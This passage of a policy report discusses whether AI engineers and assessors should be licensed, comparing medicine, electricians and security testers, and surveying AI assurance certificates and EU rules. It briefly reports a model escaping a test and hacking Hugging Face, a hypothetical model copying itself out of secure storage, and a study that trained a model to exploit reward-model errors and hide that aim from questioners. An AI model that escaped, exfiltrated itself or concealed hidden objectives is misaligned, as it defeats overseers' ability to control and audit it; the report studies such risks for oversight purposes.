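Knight and Leveson had doubted that multiple-choice questions could measure skill with safety-critical software. The bodies that examine security testers largely avoided that problem by making candidates break into a system, which gave the NCSC an exam worth requiring. A practical exam might have been a better test for the American licence, but it probably wouldn't have saved the licence, because engineers would still have had little reason to take the exam.

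Penetration testing is also a much narrower job than software engineering. Software engineers work on everything from shopping websites to pacemakers, and a mistake in a design may stay hidden for years. A penetration tester agrees with the customer which system to attack and how long to spend on it, then writes a report. Getting in proves that the weakness is real, but when a tester finds nothing, the result is as hard to interpret as when an AI assessor finds nothing.

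The order of events probably mattered as well. CHECK already had exams, approved companies and customers when the NCSC added the titles, so the NCSC only had to raise the requirements for people already doing the work. Texas created its licence before there was demand for it, and the demand never developed.

AI is changing the work of security testers. In September 2026, CREST accredited its first ten providers of AI-enabled penetration testing (Poireault, 2026, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). If AI does more of the attacking, a certificate showing that someone can break into a practice network by hand will be weaker evidence of how well their firm tests real networks.

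## Should the people who build AI systems be licensed?

A licence makes most sense for the few people who approve an AI model for use, and much less for the others who help build it. In the 2025 law review article *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma goes much further, arguing that the US government should require anyone who builds commercial AI products to have a licence, and that engineers who break the profession's rules should risk losing their livelihood, as doctors do.

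### Why license the engineer?

Sharma traces harmful AI to decisions that engineers make long before a product reaches the public, including the choice of training data, the kind of model and the tests. Some mistakes are technical, such as using house prices in Seattle to train a model that will value homes in Oaxaca. Others are ethical, such as training a chatbot on a website known for hate speech.

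In 2020 developers produced hundreds of AI tools to help doctors with COVID-19, some of which they built, tested and deployed within four weeks. One review that Sharma cites examined 62 models and found none fit for clinical use. Many of the errors were basic, so a competent engineer who was accountable for the work might well have caught them.

Employers reward speed because the company that launches first gets the profit, while other people bear much of the harm. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, several large companies had similar technology but held it back, partly because it gave false or bigoted answers. After ChatGPT came out, they released it to avoid falling behind. Google had built a facial recognition tool and decided it was too dangerous to release, but a start-up called Clearview AI sold one of its own.

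Sharma proposes licensing engineers to give them a reason for refusing unsafe work that their employers have to respect. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean careless treatment, because the doctor would be committing malpractice. A licensed AI engineer could refuse an unsafe deadline on the same grounds.

One objection to licensing engineers is that executives, not engineers, decide when to launch a product and how much testing to pay for. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) accepts that boards set priorities but says they depend on engineers to tell them what is feasible. A hospital board also sets the budget, but it can't cut so deeply that doctors have to commit malpractice.

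The hospital comparison works only if the professional standard is specific. An engineer with a Friday deadline can justify a delay much more easily with a rule that forbids anyone to use a model before certain tests are complete than with a rule to "test adequately". The licence also has to be mandatory, or managers could give the job to an unlicensed colleague.

### The board, the standards and the penalties

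US states usually issue occupational licences, but Sharma proposes a federal board because AI products cross state lines. The federal government already licenses pilots and nuclear reactor operators. The proposed board would include members of the public, and practising AI engineers could hold as few as half the seats.

The board would first have to define AI engineering. Sharma is sure that it includes training a model but leaves open whether it includes collecting the data or testing the model. A safety engineer who only tests models might therefore not need a licence.

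Applicants would study at accredited universities. Sharma says very few AI degrees now require courses in safety, security or ethics, and wants them to.

Licensed engineers would then have to follow detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for these standards is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, drafting criteria, testing them and taking public comments. That example is daunting for AI, because engineers who had begun a similar project when ChatGPT appeared would still be working on it.

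Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the rules. After a hearing, the board could fine the engineer, order more training, restrict them to certain work, or suspend or revoke the licence. Sharma notes that American medical boards are short of money and often lenient, and suggests giving enforcement to a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission.

People harmed by an AI system could sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they were never the engineer's customers. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give companies a financial reason to avoid risky work. Engineers might also have to record their decisions, so that an injured person could find out where development went wrong.

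### What could an oath add?

The oath in Sharma's title is essentially "do no harm", which the 2023 article describes as an ideal rather than a promise about results. The phrase gives little guidance for everyday engineering, because many decisions involve choosing between harms.

Sharma's example is COMPAS, a tool American courts have used in bail and sentencing decisions. Its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for Black and white defendants. But among people who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher risk score.

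Both can be true. Suppose 50 of every 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of every 100 in another. In both groups, a tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group with more reoffending | Group with less reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 | 12 |
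| Flagged people who don't | 20 | 8 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20 of 50, or 40% | 8 of 80, or 10% |

An engineer can make the last row equal only by making the tool's predictions unequal in some other way. An engineer can't tell from an oath to do no harm which inequality is worse. A safety engineer who tunes a filter against dangerous requests has a similar problem.

An oath is more useful when a profession wants to rule something out, as when the American Medical Association forbids doctors to assist in torture. If one AI engineer refuses a project, the company can find another, but if the whole profession refuses, the project probably stops. Collective refusal requires an agreed rule and a penalty for breaking it, so most of the oath's force would come from the licence.

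### The research exemption

Sharma thinks the profession may eventually create different tiers of licence, much as medicine now lets nurse practitioners do work once reserved for doctors. These tiers are less clearly a progression than the electrician's, because a nurse practitioner isn't a trainee doctor and Sharma doesn't explain how an AI engineer would move from one tier to the next.

Sharma would exempt research laboratories from licensing because the people in them aren't building products for the public, just as a medical researcher studying a new treatment in a laboratory isn't practising medicine.

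For frontier AI, this exemption is a serious weakness. Suppose that in January a developer finishes training a model that can break into well-defended networks, lets 300 employees use it, and plans to sell it in April. If the licence covers only products for the public, the engineers may not need one until April. Even if the board decided that they needed one all along because the company always meant to sell the model, a developer that kept a dangerous model for its own use would still be exempt.

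Before an AI model is released, an employee could misuse it, a thief could copy it, or the model could damage outside systems while working for the company. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed releasing Claude Mythos because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*. The model had this dangerous ability before the public could use it, so it already needed competent people to control it.

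The medical comparison is misleading here because an experimental drug mainly endangers the people who take it. A dangerous model is more like a dangerous virus, which a lab has to handle safely even if the lab never treats a patient. Sharma concedes that research may need other kinds of regulation. It would be simpler to require the licence once a model shows certain dangerous abilities, even if nobody outside the company can use it.

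### Choi's case against malpractice rules

In the malpractice suits Sharma proposes, courts would judge engineers by customary care, the standard American courts generally apply to doctors. A jury would decide whether an engineer departed from practices the field accepts, but it couldn't decide that the whole field is careless.

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) doubts that AI engineers should be judged by customary care, at least for now. Choi thinks that standard suits work that meets three conditions: it depends heavily on judgement because the science is uncertain, it will sometimes go badly wrong even when done well, and society can't do without it. Surgery is a good example. If juries could punish surgeons for every death, too few people might be willing to operate.

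AI clearly meets the condition about things going wrong. Choi is less sure that building it depends so heavily on judgement. Someone who trains a model often uses existing software, adjusts a few settings and can measure the errors, so experts may come to agree on how to do it. Choi also thought in 2024 that society could still manage without AI. The law could therefore make developers pay for harm however careful they were, even if that meant fewer AI products.

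| Legal rule | What an injured person must show | When Choi would apply it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The AI system caused the harm | Now |
| Ordinary negligence | The engineer took less than reasonable care, even if others in the field do the same | Later, where experts agree on basic standards |
| Professional malpractice | The engineer departed from practices that the field accepts | Later, where the work still depends on judgement |

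Choi argues that disagreement among experts is a reason to use customary care, because customary care leaves room for several acceptable ways of working. Choi doubts that AI needs so much room. Sharma attributes Choi's scepticism to AI being a young field without agreed standards, which is almost the opposite of Choi's reasoning.

Choi's description fits a company that adapts an existing model better than it fits a frontier developer. Engineers who train the largest models can't rely only on settings that worked before, because nobody has trained a model like theirs. The claim that society could manage without AI was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Both points make customary care more suitable for frontier AI than Choi suggests, though they don't show that engineers need licences.

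Sharma and Choi also disagree about whether an occupation must be licensed before courts will apply customary care to it. Sharma says it must, and American courts have refused to apply that standard to software. Choi replies that a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient, since courts began applying malpractice rules to doctors when medical education was still poor. Sharma is probably right about what courts would do today, but Choi gives a good reason for them to do otherwise.

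### Can a licence create standards?

Sharma thinks the lack of agreed standards is a reason to form a profession, because fields develop standards through professions. In the mid-19th century, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students couldn't write. American doctors raised their standards over the following decades through licensing, longer courses and professional associations. AI engineers could likewise begin with crude rules against the worst practices and improve them over time.

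A licensing board could be useful before its standards are perfect. It could require engineers to document their training data and to test a model on the kind of people it will serve. Those two rules alone might have stopped some of the bad COVID tools.

But the history of medicine doesn't show that licensing produced the knowledge, because doctors were also learning about bacteria at the time. A strict licensing board a century earlier might have punished doctors who refused to bleed their patients. Sharma gives a similar example from AI, where engineers once thought cleaning the training data was the best way to deal with bias and now think it isn't enough. A board could change its rules faster than a legislature, but it could still enforce a mistaken rule.

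Professional associations and bodies that offer voluntary certificates can also write standards without banning anyone from working. The failed American exam for software engineers suggests that few people would seek a credential voluntarily, so a licence might be needed to make everyone follow the standards. But engineers should first have at least a few standards worth enforcing. They have some for ordinary AI products, and far fewer for proving that a frontier model is safe.

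### Protectionism, moving abroad, large teams and open source

**Protectionism.** Critics worry that licensed engineers would keep out competitors and go easy on one another, and studies of other occupations partly support this concern. To prevent this, Sharma relies on lay members, a separate enforcement agency and antitrust law. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state dental board could face antitrust claims if the state didn't actively supervise it. But Sharma proposes a federal board, and antitrust law generally doesn't apply to federal agencies. Lay members would also need technical advice, and most people qualified to provide it work for a few large developers.

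Sharma wants a federal licence because AI crosses state borders, but a developer could avoid that licence by moving its training team to a country that doesn't require one. Congress could respond by requiring a licensed engineer to approve any model sold in the United States, wherever the developer built it. That would protect American customers, but it wouldn't control what the developer did with the model overseas.

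Hundreds of people may work on one model, so it can be hard to say who made a decision. Sharma draws an answer from the 1981 collapse of two hotel walkways in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would check it. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee found that the engineer whose seal approves a design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would hold whoever approves an AI product to the same standard.

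Making the approving engineer answer for the whole model gives that engineer a strong reason to ask questions. It also weakens the case for licensing everyone else, such as the person who cleaned the data, because the public gains less from it. However, if only the approver has a licence, the data cleaner loses the professional protection that Sharma wants to give engineers who refuse unsafe work.

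The approver's job would also be harder than a structural engineer's. A structural engineer can check the drawings and recalculate the loads, but nobody can read a trained model and see everything it might do, so the approver would have to rely on test results. An approver who lacked the time to study those results or the authority to delay a launch would mostly be there to take the blame for failures.

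**Open source.** Sharma exempts volunteers who develop open-source AI, which anyone may copy and change. But Sharma warns that people can remove the safeguards from open models, and that Clearview's founder used open-source code without having much AI expertise. The licence would cover the founder, who was selling a product, but not a volunteer who removed a model's safeguards and posted the result online for free. If Congress tried to close that gap, the law might conflict with the First Amendment, because courts could treat publishing a model as speech.

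### Licensing the company or the model

Sharma opposes licensing companies or models because it would strengthen the largest developers. An engineer with a personal licence could leave and start a rival firm, whereas one whose employer held the licence would have to stay. This is a reasonable point about small AI products, but it matters much less at the frontier, where a new firm's main problem is paying for computing power.

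In 2026 the US government moved towards approving individual models. President Trump's June executive order set up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order included a disclaimer of mandatory licensing that a White House official had pushed for, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both models, which didn't return until 1 July. Later in June, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model to the public only after officials agreed.

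Citing these steps, Adam Conner argues in a piece published by the Center for American Progress that the government now licenses models in practice. The think tank often opposes the administration, but the argument is persuasive because a company that has just watched the government pull a competitor's product is unlikely to treat the next request as optional.

Electricians can read the electrical code before an inspection, but the government hasn't published the AI framework it finished in August. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted in October that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

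Even if engineers were licensed, somebody would still need the power to keep a dangerous model from the public, because engineers can follow every rule and still produce one. But model approval comes late, when the developer may already have been using the model for months. A licensed engineer's duties could start with the training data and cover internal use. If the engineer hid a failed test, the penalty would still apply at their next job, whereas blocking a model punishes only the company.

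The government could combine the two by requiring each developer to name a licensed engineer who approves the model before anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses it. That person would certify that the required tests were done and would have the legal right to delay the model. This would probably mean licensing dozens of people instead of thousands, so the system would cost less and be harder to use as a barrier to ordinary jobs. The government would also have to publish its framework, because the public would learn very little from a signature confirming that a model met secret rules.

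## What credentials exist for people who assess AI?

People who assess AI can earn several private certificates. Most require a multiple-choice exam, and none of the main ones appears to test candidates on a frontier model. Britain has an official plan to make AI assessment a recognised profession, but the plan hasn't yet produced an exam, a register or a title.

### Britain's plan to start with people

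In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government put certifying people ahead of certifying their methods or accrediting their firms, partly because a firm with certified staff could show customers that it had the right skills. There was also some demand already. BCS, the professional body for British computing, had called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and another group had begun certifying data scientists.

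Certifying assurance methods looked slow and expensive. A 2021 survey that the government cites found that approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, took six months to a year on average. Many firms opted out because of the cost. An AI testing method could be out of date before it was certified. Assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client, so a certificate for one method might cover only a small part of a job.

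The British government counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the country, and doubted that one set of accreditation requirements could fit such a varied market. Certifying individuals first doesn't avoid this problem, because the people who work for those companies do equally varied jobs.

When the government looked, none of the existing certificates came from a UKAS-accredited issuer, but an issuer may have accreditation from another country. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, doesn't let its trainers see its exams because its accreditation requires this, according to its *Certification FAQs*. That accreditation may not cover every certificate IAPP sells.

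Certifying assessors also doesn't fix the tools they use. The government cites a World Privacy Forum report that found as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could cause harm. A certified assessor could use one of these tools exactly as instructed and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Research with the Alan Turing Institute found no clear route into AI auditing. Firms mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive and not very practical. This training resembles an apprenticeship, except that each firm decides for itself what a beginner learns and when they are ready to work alone.

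The government planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills, rather than regulate the profession straight away. Certification or registration would come later. It suggested starting with auditors because auditing is more mature than the rest of the field.

### The consortium's first year

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to do this groundwork. BCS leads it, and Emma McGuigan, a fellow of BCS, is the chair. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the group should produce in its first year:

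- a framework of the skills and knowledge that assessors need
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow it
- a list of the information that developers should give assessors for each type of work
- recommendations on data standards and on matching other countries' rules
- a paper on the profession's future, including whether to certify people or register them

The code of ethics will probably come with a professional register. If people could join just by promising to follow the code, registration would be weak evidence that they could do the job. If they also had to show that they met the skills framework, registration would be much closer to the titles that Britain's security testers now need.

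The list of information could matter as much as either. Extra training won't help an assessor much if they never see how a developer tested its model, and a published list would at least let readers of the report see what was missing.

The founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. No AI developer is a core member, but companies take part through an advisory group led by the trade association techUK. The core group knows a great deal about standards and credentials but may know less about the daily work of assessing frontier AI.

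Some members also have an interest in the outcome. BCS wants the government to require AI practitioners to register professionally, ideally with chartered status, which BCS awards. BSI sells certification. The same conflict of interest arises when electricians and contractors set the rules for apprentices. It is hard to avoid because people who know how to run a credentialing program usually already run one.

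The consortium will probably recommend certifying AI auditors first, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). In September the code, the skills framework and the work on information access were still under way, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The consortium doesn't seem to have published any of them by early December. BCS gives the consortium's initial term as one year, so it isn't late.

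Demand for a credential is uncertain. Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, told a conference in September that four in five BCS members wanted recognised training or certification in AI ethics (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*). That is promising, but people who want a course may not pay for an exam. American software engineers supported a licensing exam in a survey, but hardly anyone then took it.

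*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests a way to create demand. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, would help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure. UKAS would approve the firms that met them, giving government departments a list of suppliers to choose from. Security testers got their titles because of government demand, so this could work better than a voluntary register.

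The proposal would approve firms, so it would help individual assessors only if its requirements covered staff. It would also need a political decision to widen the institute's job. The institute has a free testing tool called Inspect, which several other countries' institutes already use. If assessors at different firms learned Inspect, an examiner could test them all on it.

The institute's staff are probably among the best-qualified assessors in the world, but their skill doesn't guarantee them access to models, because the institute can't legally compel developers to share them. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and it took 17 days for access to return.

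### What the private certificates require

ISACA, an association for IT auditors, sells certificates in AI auditing (AAIA) and AI security management (AAISM) to people who already hold an approved qualification. ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* requires applicants to have CISA, its main auditing certificate, or an approved accountancy or audit title. *How to get AAISM certified* sets a similar rule for the security certificate. ISACA also planned to launch an AI risk certificate in the second quarter of 2026.

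IAPP's certificate in AI governance (AIGP) has no such requirement. IAPP's *AIGP Exam* lists the price as $799, or $649 for members. CompTIA, which certifies IT workers, launched an AI security certificate called SecAI+ in February 2026. CompTIA's *SecAI+* recommends several years' experience but doesn't require it. ISC2, a non-profit best known for its CISSP security certificate, plans to launch an AI security exam in early 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*).

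| Certificate | Entry requirements | Exam | Practical component | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA AAIA | Active CISA, or an approved title plus a role in IT auditing or advice | 90 multiple-choice questions in 150 minutes | None listed | 10 hours of AI training a year |
| ISACA AAISM | Active CISM or CISSP (both are security certificates) | Multiple-choice exam | None listed | 10 hours of AI training a year |
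| IAPP AIGP | None listed | 100 multiple-choice questions, some on case studies, in 165 minutes | None | 20 training credits and a fee every two years |
| CompTIA SecAI+ | None; 3–4 years in IT and at least 2 in security recommended | Up to 60 questions in 60 minutes | Some performance-based questions | Every three years, by training or exam |
| ISC2 (not yet named) | Four years' paid work in cybersecurity or AI, or an approved ISC2 certificate | Pilot in December 2026 | Not announced | Not announced |

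Other organisations, including the security certifier GIAC, also sell AI security exams. The source for the SecAI+ renewal rule is *CompTIA SecAI+ (SECAI)*, a course description from the training company Fast Lane. IAPP's documents are inconsistent about its own renewal rule, since the *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) describes the 20 credits as an annual requirement.

None of the published exam outlines includes evaluating a frontier model. CompTIA's performance-based questions, in which candidates carry out a task instead of choosing an answer, are the closest thing in the table to a practical exam. But CompTIA doesn't specify which AI systems the tasks involve, and candidates have an average of one minute per question. Testing whether a frontier model can help an attacker may take a team days or weeks.

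The AAIA is the certificate most directly aimed at AI auditors, but only 21% of its exam, about 19 of the 90 questions, covers auditing tools and techniques. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, the rest covers governance, risk and how organisations run AI systems. Techniques for testing AI are one of seven topics in the largest part of the exam. If those seven had equal weight, about six questions would cover testing, and a candidate could miss them all and still do well.

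That balance suits the job most holders probably have. A bank's auditor checking whether staff reviewed an AI system's lending decisions needs to understand records, controls and responsibilities, but an assessor deciding whether a frontier model is hiding a dangerous ability needs very different skills.

IAPP's sample questions are mostly about definitions. One is about the main purpose of an AI impact assessment. The correct answer is to understand a system's potential benefits and harms, and the wrong answers include its return on investment and the computing power it needs. Someone with no training could probably guess correctly. The real exam may well be harder, but a sample question for Colorado electricians about a disconnect switch at least requires knowledge of the electrical code, not just physics.

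IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study for the AIGP exam. An apprentice electrician in Utah spends 576 hours in class, not counting on-the-job training. Many people who take the AIGP exam are already experienced lawyers or privacy managers, which makes the comparison slightly unfair, but IAPP doesn't require that experience.

### Experience in what?

Most of the entry requirements are for experience in a neighbouring field. An accountant who works in IT auditing can take the AAIA exam without having worked on an AI system, so the exam has to provide all the evidence that a certificate holder understands AI. ISACA accepts accountancy titles from Britain, Nigeria and Hong Kong, among other places, which makes the certificate easy to offer worldwide.

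ISC2 requires four years of work experience, including two years in cybersecurity and one year in at least two of the exam's subjects. CISSP holders are exempt from the whole requirement, even though they could have earned the CISSP before modern chatbots existed.

An existing auditing title has some value here, because a good auditor already knows how to take a fair sample, question a manager and write down an unwelcome finding. Teaching an auditor about AI may be quicker than teaching an AI researcher to audit, at least for checking whether a company followed its own safety policy. The researcher is probably better prepared to run technical tests of a model.

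None of the five certificates has multiple levels. ISACA's resemble a second level because candidates must already hold another credential, but there is no third level for people who can lead an audit or supervise beginners.

ISC2's exam is the most like an electrician's exam in how it was developed. About 10,000 volunteers took part in a survey of the tasks security workers do, and ISC2 wanted 3,000 people to take the pilot. ISC2 started defining the certificate in July 2026, according to *Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard* (2026), so it could go from first definition to launch in well under a year, whereas updating the American software engineers' exam would have taken about three years. These facts don't establish whether high scorers would be better at the job.

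Continuing education looks less suited to the pace of AI. The AAIA requires ten hours of AI training a year, and Utah will require electricians to average eight hours of training a year. The electrical code changes every three years, but developers release new frontier models every few months. CompTIA expects to retire the current version of its exam about three years after launch, and by then some questions may describe attacks that no longer work.

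### Graded schemes in China and Singapore

China has a graded national credential for a different kind of AI worker, the "AI trainer". The government recognised the occupation in 2020 and issued a skills standard for it in 2021. The standard has five levels, from junior worker to senior technician. The work includes labelling and managing data and helping to test and adjust AI products. Candidates take a theory test and a practical one.

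This is the national AI scheme closest in form to the electrician's ladder, but the work it covers is far removed from frontier safety. A junior trainer might mark the pedestrians in thousands of street photographs so that a car's software can learn to recognise them. The higher levels involve more analysis and teaching, but the credential is mainly for people who help build and run AI products. It doesn't qualify anyone to judge independently whether a frontier model is safe.

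Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, has a Chartered AI Engineer title, which also recognises people who build and deploy AI systems. Both countries started with builders, while Britain started with assessors. Builders are easier to examine because they can submit a working system. There are also far more of them, so more people can share the cost of running the scheme.

### Rules for the organisations that audit AI

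Some of the most detailed rules on assessors' competence apply to their employers. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and records that a company uses to control its AI. Companies can hire a certification body to check whether they meet it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those certification bodies, including the competence of their assessors.

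The certification body must define the competence each role requires, including knowledge of AI, and check that its staff have it. An audit team can combine people with different strengths. The standard doesn't require an auditor to pass a national exam or hold a personal licence, so an auditor who moves to another firm may have to prove their competence again.

UKAS assesses certification bodies partly by observing their audits. By September 2025 its assessors were doing this in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven bodies, including BSI's certification arm, were close to accreditation, and another 12 had applications in progress. An observer can see whether an auditor accepts a vague answer or asks for evidence, which a multiple-choice exam can't test. But UKAS observes only a sample of audits and accredits the organisation, so accreditation doesn't guarantee that every auditor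 there is competent.

These audits also examine how a company manages AI in general. A developer could keep excellent records, review its risks on schedule and still release a model with a dangerous ability that its tests missed.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and many co-authors proposed a more demanding system, in which outside auditors would get secure access to a developer's private information to check the developer's safety and security claims. At the lowest of the four proposed "AI Assurance Levels", auditors would examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they would check continuously and assume that the developer may be trying to deceive them.

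An assurance level describes how much the auditors saw in a particular audit and how far a reader can trust their conclusions, whereas an electrician's grade stays with the person from job to job. Grading the audit may be more useful to the public, because even a brilliant assessor can't offer much assurance after seeing only a few documents. Someone would still have to decide who was skilled enough to work at the top level, where a developer might be actively hiding things.

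The European Union comes closer to describing the qualifications an individual assessor should have. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how developers can comply. Under the code, evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger they are testing for. Examples of suitable backgrounds include a relevant doctorate or publications, the design of a widely used evaluation, or three years of relevant work.

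Developers that sign the code must also generally use qualified outside evaluators. These evaluators need expertise in the risk they assess, experience testing models, and good information security. They don't need a certificate, and the developer decides whether they are qualified.

A developer may go ahead without an outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The exception for a failed search is reasonable while experts are scarce, but it gives developers a reason to be picky. A public register of people who had passed a demanding test would make it much harder for a developer to claim that nobody qualified was available.

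## Could an exam show that someone can assess a frontier AI model?

A written exam could show that someone knows statistics, common testing mistakes and the law. But examiners would have to give them a faulty model to find out whether they can spot the fault. Researchers have run several tests like this, mostly to try out auditing methods rather than to grade people. Their results suggest that a practical exam is feasible but would take a lot of time to make reliable.

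### Is there a code to examine?

The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest thing frontier AI has to an electrical code. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying AI Act rules on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

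Much of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires judgement. When developers decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, which gives little guidance on how large the margin should be. The electrical code, by contrast, requires 2.25 cubic inches of space in an electrical box for each 12-gauge wire.

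Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to sell if it can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 38%. Whether 12 percentage points is a large enough margin depends on how much harder real attackers would push the model than the testers did, and on how much the model might improve with better tools. Two competent assessors could disagree, so an examiner couldn't fairly mark either answer wrong.

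The developer also chose the 50% limit. The Code requires developers to "describe and justify" how they decide what is acceptable and to set measurable levels of risk, but it lets them choose the levels. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and proposes a public list that would show such choices without dictating them. The list could eventually help examiners too, by showing where most developers agree.

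GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, offers even less material for an exam. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A candidate could learn that definition, but the law gives no method for working out whether a model is likely to cause a catastrophe.

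SB 53 may also change. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Developers' own frameworks tend to repeat the vague wording. An example framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, is based partly on the EU Code and also calls for "appropriate safety margins". Examiners could invent a developer, write its framework and give candidates a folder of its records, since an exam on a real company's framework would mainly test knowledge of that company. The framework might promise a hacking test of every model before release, while the records show that the only test was on an earlier version. A candidate who missed this probably shouldn't audit developers under a law like Illinois's, which is largely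 about whether a company has followed its own framework.

Official guidance can gradually turn principles into material that is easier to mark in an exam. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the legal wording of the Code's commitment on who in a company must manage risk, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and produces a detailed checklist. The electrical code's locknut rule came about in a similar way, when a panel settled a question electricians had argued over. But agreeing on who should report to the board is much easier than agreeing on how large a safety margin should be.

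### Questions with one right answer

Examiners could write fair questions on at least five subjects even without a full code. They could draw much of the syllabus from the Code's glossary, including sample sizes, statistical power, keeping test questions out of the training data, rerunning tests under different conditions, and stopping human graders' expectations from affecting their marks.

| Subject | Sample question | Answer |
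|---|---|---|
| Statistics | A model fails a dangerous task in 30 independent attempts out of 30. How high could its true success rate plausibly be? | About 10%, at 95% confidence |
| Experimental design | Volunteers who chose to use a model planned a mock attack better than those who chose not to. Why doesn't this show that the model helped? | The two groups may have differed from the start, so the researchers should have assigned people at random |
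| Known evaluation errors | A model refuses 40 of 50 hacking tasks and fails the other ten. Why can't the assessor conclude that it is unable to hack? | A refusal shows nothing about ability, and an attacker may find a way round it |
| Legal duties | The EU Code presumes that a large developer has divided up responsibility for risk properly if it meets certain conditions. Can its head of product also be the executive who monitors risk? | No |
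| Incident reporting | A model copies itself out of a developer's secure storage. How soon must a developer that follows the Code send the AI Office a first report? | Within five days of becoming aware of it |

The statistics question matters because an assessor can mistake repeated failure for inability. A model with a true success rate of 10% would still fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time, yet an attacker who could try 50 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. An assessor who reported after 30 failures that the model "can't do it" would be badly wrong, and an exam could catch that misunderstanding in two minutes.

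The question about refusals tests for a similar weakness. Under the Code, evaluators should try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the relevant attackers would, and should look for refusals and software bugs that make the model seem weaker than it is.

Reporting deadlines are the easiest thing to examine, though the right answer depends on where the candidate works, as it does with the electrical code. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

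The Code has many other numbers, but they are mostly about paperwork. For example, developers must include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in their reports, and must usually update the report on their most capable models every six months. An electrician who follows the box rule makes a wire less likely to overheat, but an assessor who knows every deadline in the Code may not know how to find out whether a model is dangerous.

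### Models with planted flaws

A practical exam for AI assessors could work like the fault-finding part of Britain's AM2 test for electricians. Examiners would train a model to have a particular flaw, hide it as well as they could, and see whether the candidate found it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues tried this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model a secret aim of getting high scores from its reward model, the automated grader that developers use in training. First they trained it on invented documents describing 52 mistakes that such graders supposedly make, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of those mistakes. It also exploited others that they hadn't trained it to exploit, which suggested that it had learned the general aim and not just a few specific habits. They also trained it not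 to reveal the aim when questioned.

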